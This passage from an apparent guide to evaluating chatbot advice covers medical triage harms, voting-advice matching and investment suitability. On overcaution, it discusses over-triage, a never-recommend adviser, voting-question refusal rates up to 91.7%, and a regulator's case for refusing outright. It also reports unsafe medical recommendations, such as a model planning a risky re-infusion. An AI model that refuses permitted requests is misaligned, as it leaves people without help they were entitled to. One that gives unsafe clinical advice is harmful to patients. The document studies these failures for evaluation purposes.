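A researcher can also ask directly whether following a response would hurt someone. The grading instructions in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) contain a usable yes-or-no rule. A response is harmful if it makes an unsafe recommendation (*commission*), leaves out a clearly necessary step (*omission*), or gives a wrong diagnosis that would lead a clinician into harmful treatment. Slight imprecision that wouldn't change the outcome doesn't count as harmful.

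*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the risk of commission. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to a cancer drug infusion and wants the next dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable and planned the infusion, with extra medication and a slower drip. GPT-5.5 told the doctor to hold the dose, contact the oncologist and refer the patient urgently to an allergist.

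An expert can see the dangerous instruction in the first reply. Omissions are harder to spot, and a frightened reader would have no way to tell that anything was missing, so graders need a list of what a reply should include. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a September 2026 test, uses such a list to check for *safety-netting*, which means telling patients what changes to watch for and when to get help. In the 60 replies per model where it applied, ChatGPT gave complete safety-net advice 73.3% of the time, Gemini 63.3% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 50.0%. In the 30 replies per model that called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4.

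Wu and colleagues built NOHARM, the most thorough test of both kinds of harm so far, from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They chose 100 cases in ten specialties and altered details that could identify patients. Then they wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Eight models generated good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case, and physicians condensed these into a list of 4,249.

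Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 means that taking it could, and a 5 is neutral. Ratings further from 5 indicate more severe potential harm. For clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with HealthBench's 22.5% disagreement, because it uses a looser definition of agreement than an identical verdict. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

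The researchers compared 20 recent general models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. In a linked trial with 101 generalist physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' plans, but the doctors often left out good recommendations the model had offered.

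These rates don't measure a patient's chance of severe harm from asking a chatbot. The users are doctors, the cases had puzzled a doctor, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model grader often scored an action as missing when the reply only implied it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe responses to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions.

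Counting omissions also rewards longer answers. NOHARM's ranking hardly changed when the researchers penalised length, which is reassuring for a test about doctors. But the woman with the sore calf stopped reading after the stretches. For the public, a complete reply that gives its warning late may be worse than a short one that opens with it, yet a checklist of omissions would score the complete reply higher.

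### When the average hides a grave error

Rare errors barely change an average score. To expose them, HealthBench includes a measure that takes the worst of several replies to the same question. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that scores fall by a third on this measure.

Suppose clinicians grade all 600 answers from each of two of the student's models. They mark each answer out of 100 and record any error as mild, moderate or severe. An answer with a severe error gets 20 marks. Answers without a severe error average 86 for Model A and 80 for Model B. These figures are invented.

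| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mark | 84.7 | 79.7 |
| Mild errors | 30 | 90 |
| Moderate errors | 6 | 15 |
| Severe errors | 12 | 3 |
| Weighted errors (1:8:24) | 366 | 282 |

Model A has the higher mean score and fewer than half as many errors, but four times as many severe errors. The 12 answers with severe errors lower its mean by only 1.3 marks, from 86 to 84.7. A slightly friendlier tone in the other 588 answers could raise the mean by the same amount.

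The last row uses NOHARM's weights, in which a moderate error counts as much as eight mild ones and a severe error as much as 24. Model B is better on this measure. If a severe error instead counts as much as *w* mild ones, and a moderate error counts a third as much as a severe one, Model A's total is 30 + 14*w* and Model B's is 90 + 8*w*. The totals are equal at *w* = 10, so Model A is better if a severe error is less than ten times as bad as a mild one.

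NOHARM's weights don't establish where that line belongs. Wu and colleagues chose them from a grid of possible values because small changes to them left the ranking of models stable. Stability is a sensible criterion, but it isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The weight is a judgement, like the student's factor of ten for under-triage, so it is safer to publish the number of errors at each level of severity and let readers apply their own weights.

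Separate counts can also show how a model's error rate varies with the severity of harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted harmful next steps into four tiers by the worst likely result. The researchers then presented those steps to models as a clinician's own reasoning. One version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% of the mild ones and 11.1% of those that could cause death. A single rate would hide both this difference and how often the model still repeated potentially fatal advice.

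The student should also check how many patients the severe errors involve. Each scenario produces 15 answers per model, so Model A's 12 severe errors could all concern one patient. That would be a single blind spot, like ChatGPT Health's with asthma, which the developer might be able to fix. Twelve errors spread over twelve patients would be more worrying, because they would suggest that new patients are at risk too.

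### The cost of too much caution

An evaluation that counts only harm from missed illness overlooks the errors of advice that is too cautious. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both recommended more urgent care than necessary for a patient with a kidney infection, because the infection might get worse. The British health service's online checker judged that case correctly, but it offered a nurse's call to a patient with acute glaucoma who needed the emergency department. Both chatbots got the glaucoma case right because of the same caution that led them to overstate the urgency of the kidney infection.

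Over-triage burdens many people when most of those asking are well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people write in and 50 need same-day care. A model tells 48 of the 50 to seek care that day, along with 30% of the other 950. Only about one in seven of the 333 people it sends needed to go. The other 285 may lose a day's pay or have to pay a consultation fee, and they lengthen the queue for the 48. Some will also take the next warning less seriously. NOHARM's raters were told to consider only medical harm to the patient, so its scores leave out most of these effects.

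Over-triage also depends on how much the person can tell the model. When the non-urgent cases in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study included test results or examination findings, 34.4% of ChatGPT Health's replies over-triaged them. The figure was 95.3% when the cases gave only symptoms and history. Most people at home have only their symptoms. But sending somebody with a sore throat for a test may be reasonable when nobody has done one, so some of those errors are again disagreements about whether the case was labelled correctly.

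Refusing to answer is the extreme form of caution. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser that never recommended anything and found the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model they tested. A real refusal usually comes with advice to see a doctor, so it does less damage when a doctor is easy to reach. The student's users have no clinician at hand, and if they read "I can't give medical advice, please consult a professional", they still don't know whether to go tonight or next week.

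The student counts such replies separately, as "unclear". Otherwise a model could lower its under-triage rate just by declining to answer the hard questions. Replies with no explicit recommendation were rare in the November 2026 study of breathing problems, at 1.3% for ChatGPT-5.5, 2.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.0% for Grok 4.1.

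## What counts as good voting advice when no vote is correct?

Which party a person should vote for depends on what that person wants, so nobody can settle it the way two clinicians can settle which of the student's patients need care today. But some questions people ask chatbots before an election have plainly right and wrong answers. An evaluator should therefore separate three tasks: giving facts about how to vote, describing what the parties propose, and matching a voter to a party.

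### Three tasks with different standards

Facts about voting include the registration deadline, the polling hours and the documents to bring. The reference answer is whatever the election authority publishes for the voter's area on the day of the test. Officials update this information, so the tester should save a copy. As in medicine, some mistakes are more serious than others. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in a US study covered by NPR, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% could mislead a voter.

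A description of a party's proposals can also be checked against a reference answer, though that answer takes more work to find. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes Wahl.Chat, a German chatbot whose design suggests some criteria for grading. It relies on party manifestos, attributes each position to the party instead of presenting it as fact, and tells the user when a party hasn't addressed the point. An evaluator who expects every party to have a position on every issue would wrongly mark that last kind of answer as a failure.

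An evaluation can take a party's positions from its manifesto or from a panel of political scientists, who may judge from the party's record that it stands further left or right than it claims. Either source is defensible, but the specification should name one, because the same model can be accurate according to one and wrong according to the other.

Matching voters to parties has no such source of reference answers. A person's actual vote is a poor substitute, since they may have misunderstood the parties or cared about something they never mentioned to the model. A tester can check only whether a recommendation follows from the voter's stated preferences, which requires a rule for choosing a party from those preferences.

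### The proximity formula

Voting advice applications, such as StemWijzer in the Netherlands and Wahl-O-Mat in Germany, have used such rules since long before chatbots existed. They are online questionnaires that compare a user's answers on policy issues with the answers of parties or candidates. A common rule gives party *j* the score

M<sub>j</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> · |x<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>ij</sub>|

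where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the party's position and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of the issue. A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores zero, and disagreement makes the score more negative, especially on heavily weighted issues. The party with the highest score is the match.

Suppose a voter is at 3 on taxes and 9 on immigration, on scales from 1 to 11, and cares far more about taxes. The positions and parties here are invented.

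| Party | Distance on taxes | Distance on immigration | Score with weights 5 and 1 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (5, 9) | 2 | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| B, at (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| C, at (6, 6) | 3 | 3 | −18 | −6 |

Party A wins if taxes and immigration have equal weight, and Party B wins if taxes have a weight of 5 and immigration a weight of 1. The parties tie when taxes count 2.5 times as much as immigration. The "correct" match therefore depends on a number that the voter almost certainly never chose, because voters tick a box such as "very important" and a designer decides how much weight that answer gets.

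Designers of voting applications weight issues differently. Smartvote, the main Swiss application, gives its heaviest issues four times the weight of its lightest. In Denmark's Kandidattest, run by the newspaper Politiken, each further step of disagreement adds 9 penalty points on an important question, 6 on a neutral one and 3 on an unimportant one. If the voter in the example marked taxes as important and immigration as neutral, Kandidattest would give taxes 1.5 times the weight of immigration, and Party A would win.

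The advice also depends on how distance is measured. Smartvote squares the weighted differences, adds them up and takes the square root, which penalises one large disagreement more than several small ones. With equal weights, Party C's distance from the voter is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, while Party B's is 5, so C overtakes B for second place. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) found that switching between methods changed how often Smartvote would recommend a party by up to 105%. It also found that some parties could be recommended about four times as often if their candidates softened every "yes" to "rather yes". *The design effects of voting advice applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) used the answers of real StemWijzer users and also found that the advice depended strongly on the method.

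Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026), in *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, obtained the Kandidattest's code and tested small changes on simulated users. Raising one penalty by one point changed the top party in up to about 10% of cases. Adding one point to every penalty changed it in 9% of cases, even though this can't alter the order of the candidates' raw totals. The program rounds its percentages to whole numbers, which creates and breaks ties, so rounding must explain the second result and probably explains much of the first. Dropping one question that the user had marked as important changed the top party in more than 30% of cases, which is harder to explain by rounding. However, the simulated users answered at random, and real voters' answers are more consistent with one another.

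An evaluator who uses the formula should therefore compute the match under several reasonable combinations of weights and distance measures, and accept any party that is the best match under at least one of them. In the example, both A and B would pass. Party C would fail whatever the weights, because A is closer to the voter on both issues. The evaluator can therefore count a recommendation of C as a mistake without judging which issue matters most. Such clear mistakes become rarer as the number of issues grows, because even a poor match will usually be closer to the voter than a good match on at least one issue.

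### Six thousand German voters

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used the formula to test a general-purpose model on the preferences of 6,022 survey respondents who said they had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change versus economic growth, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers uploaded these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in batches of 20 people, without details such as age or education, and told it to fill in the party each person should vote for. The paper describes the advice as based on preferences and priorities alone, but its list of the columns kept for the upload also includes the party each person had voted for.

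Gemini chose the same party as an "expert model" for just under 70% of respondents. The expert model is the proximity formula, weighted by the respondents' own importance ratings, with party positions taken from a survey of political scientists. Most mismatches were between two parties on the left or two parties on the right. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, while the expert model recommended it to 19% (20% in the paper's conclusion), and about 15% had voted for it. The additional AfD recommendations went mostly to people whom the expert model matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended Die Linke, a small far-left party, to 2% of respondents, and the expert model recommended it to 5%.

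Chance explains only part of this. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, Gemini named the same party as before for 85% of respondents and agreed with the expert model for 67%. Even if every answer that changed between runs was a mismatch both times, at least about 17% of respondents got the same mismatched party twice. The AfD's share was nearly identical in both runs.

The mismatches could come from Gemini's information about the parties or from how it weighs the issues, and the study can't show which. Earlier research that Atkinson and Saproza cite found that models had difficulty placing German parties where the parties place themselves. A follow-up could ask the model for each party's position and put those numbers into the formula. If the result matched the model's recommendations, the mismatches would come from its information about the parties. Another test would be to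 supply the party positions in the prompt.

The study's most hopeful result is that, for just over half of respondents, Gemini chose a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party for just over a third and a worse match for just over 12%. The predicted improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

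These gains are easy to overstate. The least interested voters gained more because their actual votes were further from what the formula would choose, not because they got better advice. Gemini's shortfall against the expert model hardly varied with interest or education. Some of these voters may have misunderstood the parties, but others may have voted because of pensions, a leader or distrust of a party, none of which the formula includes. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that using only three issues leaves out many good reasons for a vote.

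The study also tested only one model and gave it voters' views as numbers in a table, though few voters state their views this way. The model handled 20 people at once, which could have affected its answers because its advice to earlier voters could influence its advice to later ones. A small comparison of batched and individual prompts would show whether this matters.

### Profiles with a known party

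A tester can avoid arguments over weights by giving a fictitious voter the same answers as one party. That party is then at distance zero from the voter, so it is the best match under any weights and any measure of distance, unless another party gave identical answers. This makes the reference answer unusually secure but the voter less realistic, since few people agree with a party about everything. A model that fails this easy test is unlikely to do better with a voter whose views are mixed.

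The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) tested four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat) before the parliamentary election of October 2025. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that it used 200 voter profiles for each party in parliament, but Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500 and says the chatbots had to name the three best matches. The authority's *AP warns* (2025) reports that the right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. With equal numbers of profiles for 15 parties, those two should have come first in about 13% of cases. The chatbots almost never put some other parties first, including the Christian Democratic CDA, even when the profile matched that party's views exactly.

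Pollsters expected the two favoured parties to win the most seats, so if the authority had scored the chatbots against real votes, a habit of naming the front-runners would have looked like skill. Using equal numbers of profiles for large and small parties exposes that habit. The pattern also resembles the German one, in that the models roughly identified the voter's side of politics but then chose the wrong party on that side.

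A Danish team led by Stephanie Brandl ran a similar test in February and March 2026, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*. They built fictitious voters from election candidates' answers to a voting advice questionnaire, then asked several models to recommend a party. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. The models' own answers to political questions placed them at the centre or to its left, but that alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the favoured parties range from the far left to the free-market right.

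Individual candidates' positions make more realistic voter profiles than official party lines do, but they make the reference answer less certain. A candidate who dissents from the leadership may be closer to a rival party, and a model that recommended that party would be marked wrong. Before using these profiles, a tester should check that the formula matches each candidate to their own party, and exclude any it doesn't.

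The Hungarian test is the smallest of the three and the most fully documented. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based advocacy group, ran it in March 2026 and published the results in *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). The researchers used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini with Hungarian settings and a clean session each time. They took five sets of views from a Hungarian voting advice application, each matching one party's positions. For each set, they made two separate requests, one asking whom to vote for and the other asking what percentage the views matched each party. They made each request ten times on each chatbot, for 200 answers in total.

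When asked whom to vote for, Gemini identified the governing party, Fidesz, in all ten replies to the Fidesz profile, and ChatGPT identified it in five. With the profile of Tisza, the main opposition party, Gemini identified the right party once and ChatGPT never did. ChatGPT named the small Democratic Coalition as the closest match in half of its replies to that profile, and it discussed parties that weren't standing in all ten. Simon notes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, a later summary of the research, that Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority.

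Ten replies is a small sample. A chatbot that picked Tisza a quarter of the time would still miss it ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests. But the contrast with Fidesz is large, and the discussion of parties that weren't standing suggests that ChatGPT's information about Hungarian politics was out of date. Newness alone doesn't keep chatbots from recommending a party, since the Dutch chatbots recommended the fairly young JA21 surprisingly often. A model's sources also matter. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that models tended to send left-leaning voters to the Communist Party in Japan's February 2026 election, and that researchers traced this to the sources the models could access.

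The percentages also varied between replies. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with one other party at 25–35% in one reply and 60–70% in another. A tester who asked only once would have recorded one of these ranges as ChatGPT's assessment.

Liberties also found that the replies rarely addressed whether a vote would have any effect. The Democratic Coalition had little chance of passing the 5% threshold for seats, and a voter would probably want to know that before voting for it. Evaluators can give credit for mentioning the threshold without deciding whether the voter should care.

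### Should a chatbot recommend a party at all?

The Dutch authority concluded from its test that companies should stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots should decline such requests just as they decline requests for help with improvised weapons. The authority objects both to the chatbots' errors and to methods that nobody outside the company can check. A voter who gets a bad match from a chatbot has no way to notice it, whereas StemWijzer's users can see which answers produced their result.

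De León, Votta and colleagues note in *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* that many people seek voting advice only days before an election, which leaves little time to discover a mistake. Liberties would allow personal voting advice only from providers that meet high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability. Brazil's electoral court went further and banned chatbot voting advice outright in March 2026.

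In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) argues that a ban like Brazil's would lose something valuable, and favours independent audits instead. Ordinary voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. Atkinson and Saproza make the same point and add that a chatbot lets voters raise the issues that matter to them, while a questionnaire's designers choose the issues in advance. On this view, voters who know least about the parties would lose most if chatbots refused to advise them.

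The case for refusing depends on what people do after a refusal. If they open StemWijzer, they lose little. If they vote from habit or stay at home, even a match that is right 70% of the time might help them. Studies that send voter profiles to chatbots can't show what people would do, because no real person receives the reply. The case for refusing is stronger where a good alternative exists, as in the Netherlands, and where tests have found the chatbots badly wrong.

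The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The Dutch authority says StemWijzer doesn't give voting advice, because it only shows where the parties stand and which ones fit the user best. But a chatbot that ranked every party and explained the ranking would do much the same thing. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University who is hopeful about chatbots as a way to learn about politics, still thinks users should ask them about parties rather than ask for recommendations.

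An evaluator can't simply count refusals, because a reply can refuse and recommend at once. In the Hungarian test, both chatbots often said they couldn't tell the user how to vote and then described which parties fitted best. Graders need separate labels for naming one party, ranking several, describing them without a ranking, and declining altogether. They should also record whether a reply that declines directs the voter to a useful source.

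Declining to recommend a party is sometimes the better reply, whatever one's view of good voting advice. Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Can AI decide how I vote?* describes a Spanish study that put 1,220 queries to five assistants in January 2026. The queries included which party to vote for if housing is one's main concern. ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of cases and Grok in 35.8%, while Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity declined more than 90% of the time. One person worried about housing may want rent controls while another wants developers to build more freely, so an assistant that knows only the concern can't tell which party suits the voter. A good adviser would ask what the voter wants done.

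Refusals also distort accuracy scores. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* reports a test of 12 models with 1,440 short American prompts. In each prompt, the user described their politics and asked whether to vote Democrat or Republican. The models refused 51.4% of the time, and all 700 of their recommendations matched the user's stated side. Most of those went to users who called themselves either liberal or conservative on both social and economic issues, who are among the easiest to match. A model that answers only the easy cases can score 100%, so the evaluator should also report the share of all prompts that received a correct match.

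Refusal rates in that test ran from 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, which Atkinson and Saproza used to advise thousands of Germans. The American prompts allowed "I cannot assist you" as one of three answers, while the German prompt required a party name and forbade any comment. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers in ordinary accounts just before the 2026 US midterms. To measure how often voters get a recommendation, an evaluator has to let the model answer in its own words.

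## What counts as good investment advice?

A year's profit is a poor measure of investment advice, because it depends mostly on luck and ignores the risk that the client took. Investment advice looks easier to score than voting advice because its returns can eventually be measured, but an evaluator who asked three models for a portfolio and ranked them by profit a year later could put bad advice first. For example, telling somebody to put next month's rent into shares is bad advice even if prices happen to rise.

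### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose a model's portfolio really is better than a benchmark, such as a fund that holds the whole market, and beats it by an average of *a* percentage points a year. The yearly difference varies around that average with a standard deviation of *s* points. After *T* years, the standard error of the average difference is *s*/√*T*. Researchers usually want an average at least two standard errors above zero, which takes about

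T = (2s/a)² years

With invented figures of *a* = 2 and *s* = 10, the evaluator needs 100 years. This portfolio has about a 58% chance of beating the benchmark in any single year, compared with 50% for a portfolio with no advantage. The table shows how many years the evaluator needs for other invented values.

| Standard deviation of the yearly difference | True advantage of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
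|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 years | 25 years | 4 years |
| 10 points | 400 years | 100 years | 16 years |
| 20 points | 1,600 years | 400 years | 64 years |

Even after that wait, a portfolio with this advantage would pass the test only about half the time. Checking prices daily doesn't shorten the wait, because daily prices improve the estimate of how much a portfolio fluctuates far more than the estimate of how fast it grows. Asking the model for more portfolios doesn't help much, because the same market movements affect all of them.

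Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, let six models trade US shares in replays of 2020, 2022 and 2026, for a total of 91 runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. No run had a significant *alpha*, the return left over after accounting for the market and for styles such as growth shares. This is weak evidence that the models had no skill, because by the arithmetic above, a year is too short to reveal modest skill. Wang's comparison with random choices is better evidence. On average, a run's decisions ranked at the 54th percentile among random shares from the same sector on the same day, compared with the 50th expected from no skill.

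### When the model already knows what happened

Testing a model on past years avoids waiting for results, but the model may have read about those years in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

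Trading results show a similar drop. *Profit Mirage* (2025) compares how five trading systems built on GPT-4o performed in 2021, which the model's training data covered, and in late 2024, which it didn't. All five did much worse in the later period. The Sharpe ratio of one system, TradingAgents, fell by 56%. This ratio measures return per unit of risk. The researchers chose periods with similar market conditions, but the match can't be exact. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a drop alone can't prove that a model was remembering. It reviews 18 studies of trading systems and finds that none fully documented what its models might already know.

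Hindsight can also enter through the test's own data. Wang tried a simple rule that buys shares after good company news and bets against them after bad news. It earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when Wang used the time of publication, because many headlines had come out after the market closed. Hindsight also affected the choice of 56 companies, which were included because they are large today. Holding equal amounts of each would have gained 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, but nobody in 2020 could have known which companies would be large today.

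Hiding company names and dates makes it harder for a model to recall what happened, though other details can still reveal the episode. Testing only on dates after the training data ends is safer, but *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) notes that this shortens the test period with each new model and makes it hard to compare models over the same dates.

The surest way to rule out hindsight is to record recommendations today and track how they perform. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, have done this daily since August 2025 with versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to a summary by Altiorem, a research library, the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.748% over six months, which was statistically significant. When the researchers compared each share with companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the advantage fell to 0.644%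 and was no longer significant. The models had mostly bought a kind of share that was doing well, though six months is too short to rule out a small amount of skill.

### Suitability

The alternative to waiting for returns is to judge the advice on what the adviser could have known when giving it. There are at least four standards for doing so, and one invented client is enough to show how they differ. She is 30, with a secure job, no debts and £20,000 in savings. She hopes to buy a flat in four years, needs £18,000 for the deposit and says she is happy to take a lot of risk. Four models give her different advice:

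- put everything in a savings account
- put half in a world share fund and half in a bond fund
- put everything in the world share fund
- put everything in five technology companies

Advice is *suitable* if it fits the client's goals, horizon (when they will need the money), willingness to take risk and *capacity for loss* (how much they can lose without giving up something important). This client is willing to take risk but has little capacity for loss. If shares fell by 40% and bonds held their value, she would have £12,000 left in the world share fund or £16,000 in the half-and-half portfolio, so only the savings account would protect the deposit.

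Regulators require licensed advisers to give suitable advice. They don't regulate general-purpose chatbots in the same way, as Britain's FCA reaffirmed in International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*. It is still reasonable to evaluate ChatGPT by the same standard, since a client's need for a deposit doesn't depend on who advises her.

Requiring advice to suit the client excludes some portfolios but seldom identifies a single best one. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, avoid having to identify one by testing which facts about a client change the advice. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, investment horizon and other characteristics varied independently, and asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build each a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the advice from the client's characteristics.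 For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. The largest GPT-5.4 model's advice depended more on the other characteristics. If a model's advice barely depends on when clients need their money, it will be unsuitable for some of them, whatever the right portfolio is.

Relying on stated risk tolerance is also a problem because people's answers change. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey in which 41% of households gave a different answer two years later. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven current models, once with each answer and every other fact unchanged. Changing the answer moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, while repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some of this movement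 is legitimate, since people do change their minds. But when clients rated their willingness to take risk at 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth.

An evaluator can also test one step of suitability separately, such as judging how much risk a client can take. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) gave 1,720 client profiles to four closed and four open-weight models and asked them to score each client's risk level from roughly −14 (very cautious) to 28 (very adventurous). For cautious clients, the scores from the best open-weight model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, averaged 7.0 points above the "ideal", about the same as the best closed model, GPT-4o, at 7.3. GPT-4o mini's scores averaged 12.7 points above it.

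The size of these errors means little, though. Chawla and colleagues used −5 as the ideal score for every client in the cautious band, which runs from −14 to 5. A model that correctly scored a client at 3 would therefore appear to be 8 points too high. The prompt also contained a scoring sheet, so the test partly measured whether models could follow the sheet and add up. The sheet contradicts the paper's rules, because it adds a point for investing more than 20% of monthly income while the paper deducts two for investing more than 30%.

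### Diversification, fees and risk

A second approach scores the portfolio without asking whom it is for. A portfolio is *diversified* if its value doesn't depend heavily on a few companies, industries or countries. A common measure of concentration is

H = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>²

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the money in holding *i*. Five equal holdings give 0.2 and a single holding gives 1. The evaluator has to break funds down into the companies they own, or a world share fund with thousands of companies would also score 1. Fees are easy to look up, and the usual measure of risk is how much the portfolio's value has fluctuated.

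Suppose the evaluator passes any portfolio with less than 10% in one company and fees below 0.3% a year. The advice to buy five technology companies fails. The savings account and both fund portfolios pass, although they would expose the client's deposit to very different losses.

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, used this approach on ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini. Each prompt described an investor aged 15, 30 or 50 with $10,000 and a low, medium or high appetite for risk. They sent each of the 27 combinations of model, age and risk appetite ten times and compared the portfolios with a global stock fund. The models put over 93% of the stock money into US companies, against 59% for the fund. More than half of the money went into single shares or actively managed funds, which usually charge more than index funds. Up to 28% went into the three shares that investors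 had traded most in the previous three months, against 9% for the fund. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested later, concentrated even more on the dominant industries.

Over the next 18 months, risk-adjusted returns for two of the three original models didn't differ significantly from the fund's. Winder and colleagues attribute this to a boom in technology shares, so a test based on returns would have missed the concentration.

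The tracking study by Carlin and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT kept 18% to 20% of its portfolio in Nvidia and that the companies the models chose had nearly ten times as much news coverage as the average firm.

### Agreement with professional advisers

An evaluator can instead describe the same clients to human advisers and to models, and count a model's advice as good if it resembles the advisers' advice. This captures considerations that no formula includes. Suppose seven of ten advisers recommend the half-and-half portfolio to the invented client because she is young and people often buy later than they plan. By this standard, the savings account is too cautious and the world share fund is too risky.

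*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's College London, 2026) compares how 190 advisers and nine models chose among seven portfolios, from cautious to adventurous, for ten fictional wealthy clients. Most models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. Under the researchers' assumptions about future returns, £100,000 would grow over 20 years to £230,700 with the average adviser's recommendation and to £189,100 with the most cautious model's. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the first figure to £190,300, only £1,200 more than the second.

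Advisers are also an imperfect standard. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that advisers who held more shares themselves also tended to hold more for their real clients. The advisers answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models existed. One version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall spread of choices, but a model could do that and still give the adventurous portfolios to the wrong clients.

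### Life-cycle theory

Economists use *life-cycle theory* as a standard that doesn't depend on advisers' habits. Under this theory, people save while they work and spend in retirement so that their standard of living stays fairly steady. Their future pay counts as part of their wealth. If that pay is secure, it resembles a safe investment, so a young person with decades of work ahead can put more of their savings into stocks. As retirement approaches, less future pay remains, and the proportion of savings in stocks should fall.

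In a simple version of the theory, the share of *total* wealth to hold in stocks is

m = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

where μ − *r* is the extra return expected from stocks over a safe account, σ is the standard deviation of stock returns and γ is how strongly the person dislikes risk. With invented values of 4%, 20% and 4, *m* is 25%. If the client's future pay is worth £400,000 today, her total wealth is £420,000, and she should hold £105,000 in stocks. She has only £20,000, so all of it goes into the world share fund. At 60, with £300,000 saved and £100,000 of pay to come, she should hold £100,000 in stocks, or a third of her savings.

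This simple version leaves out the flat. Including it would lower the recommended share of stocks, so an evaluator who uses life-cycle theory needs to state which expenses the model includes.

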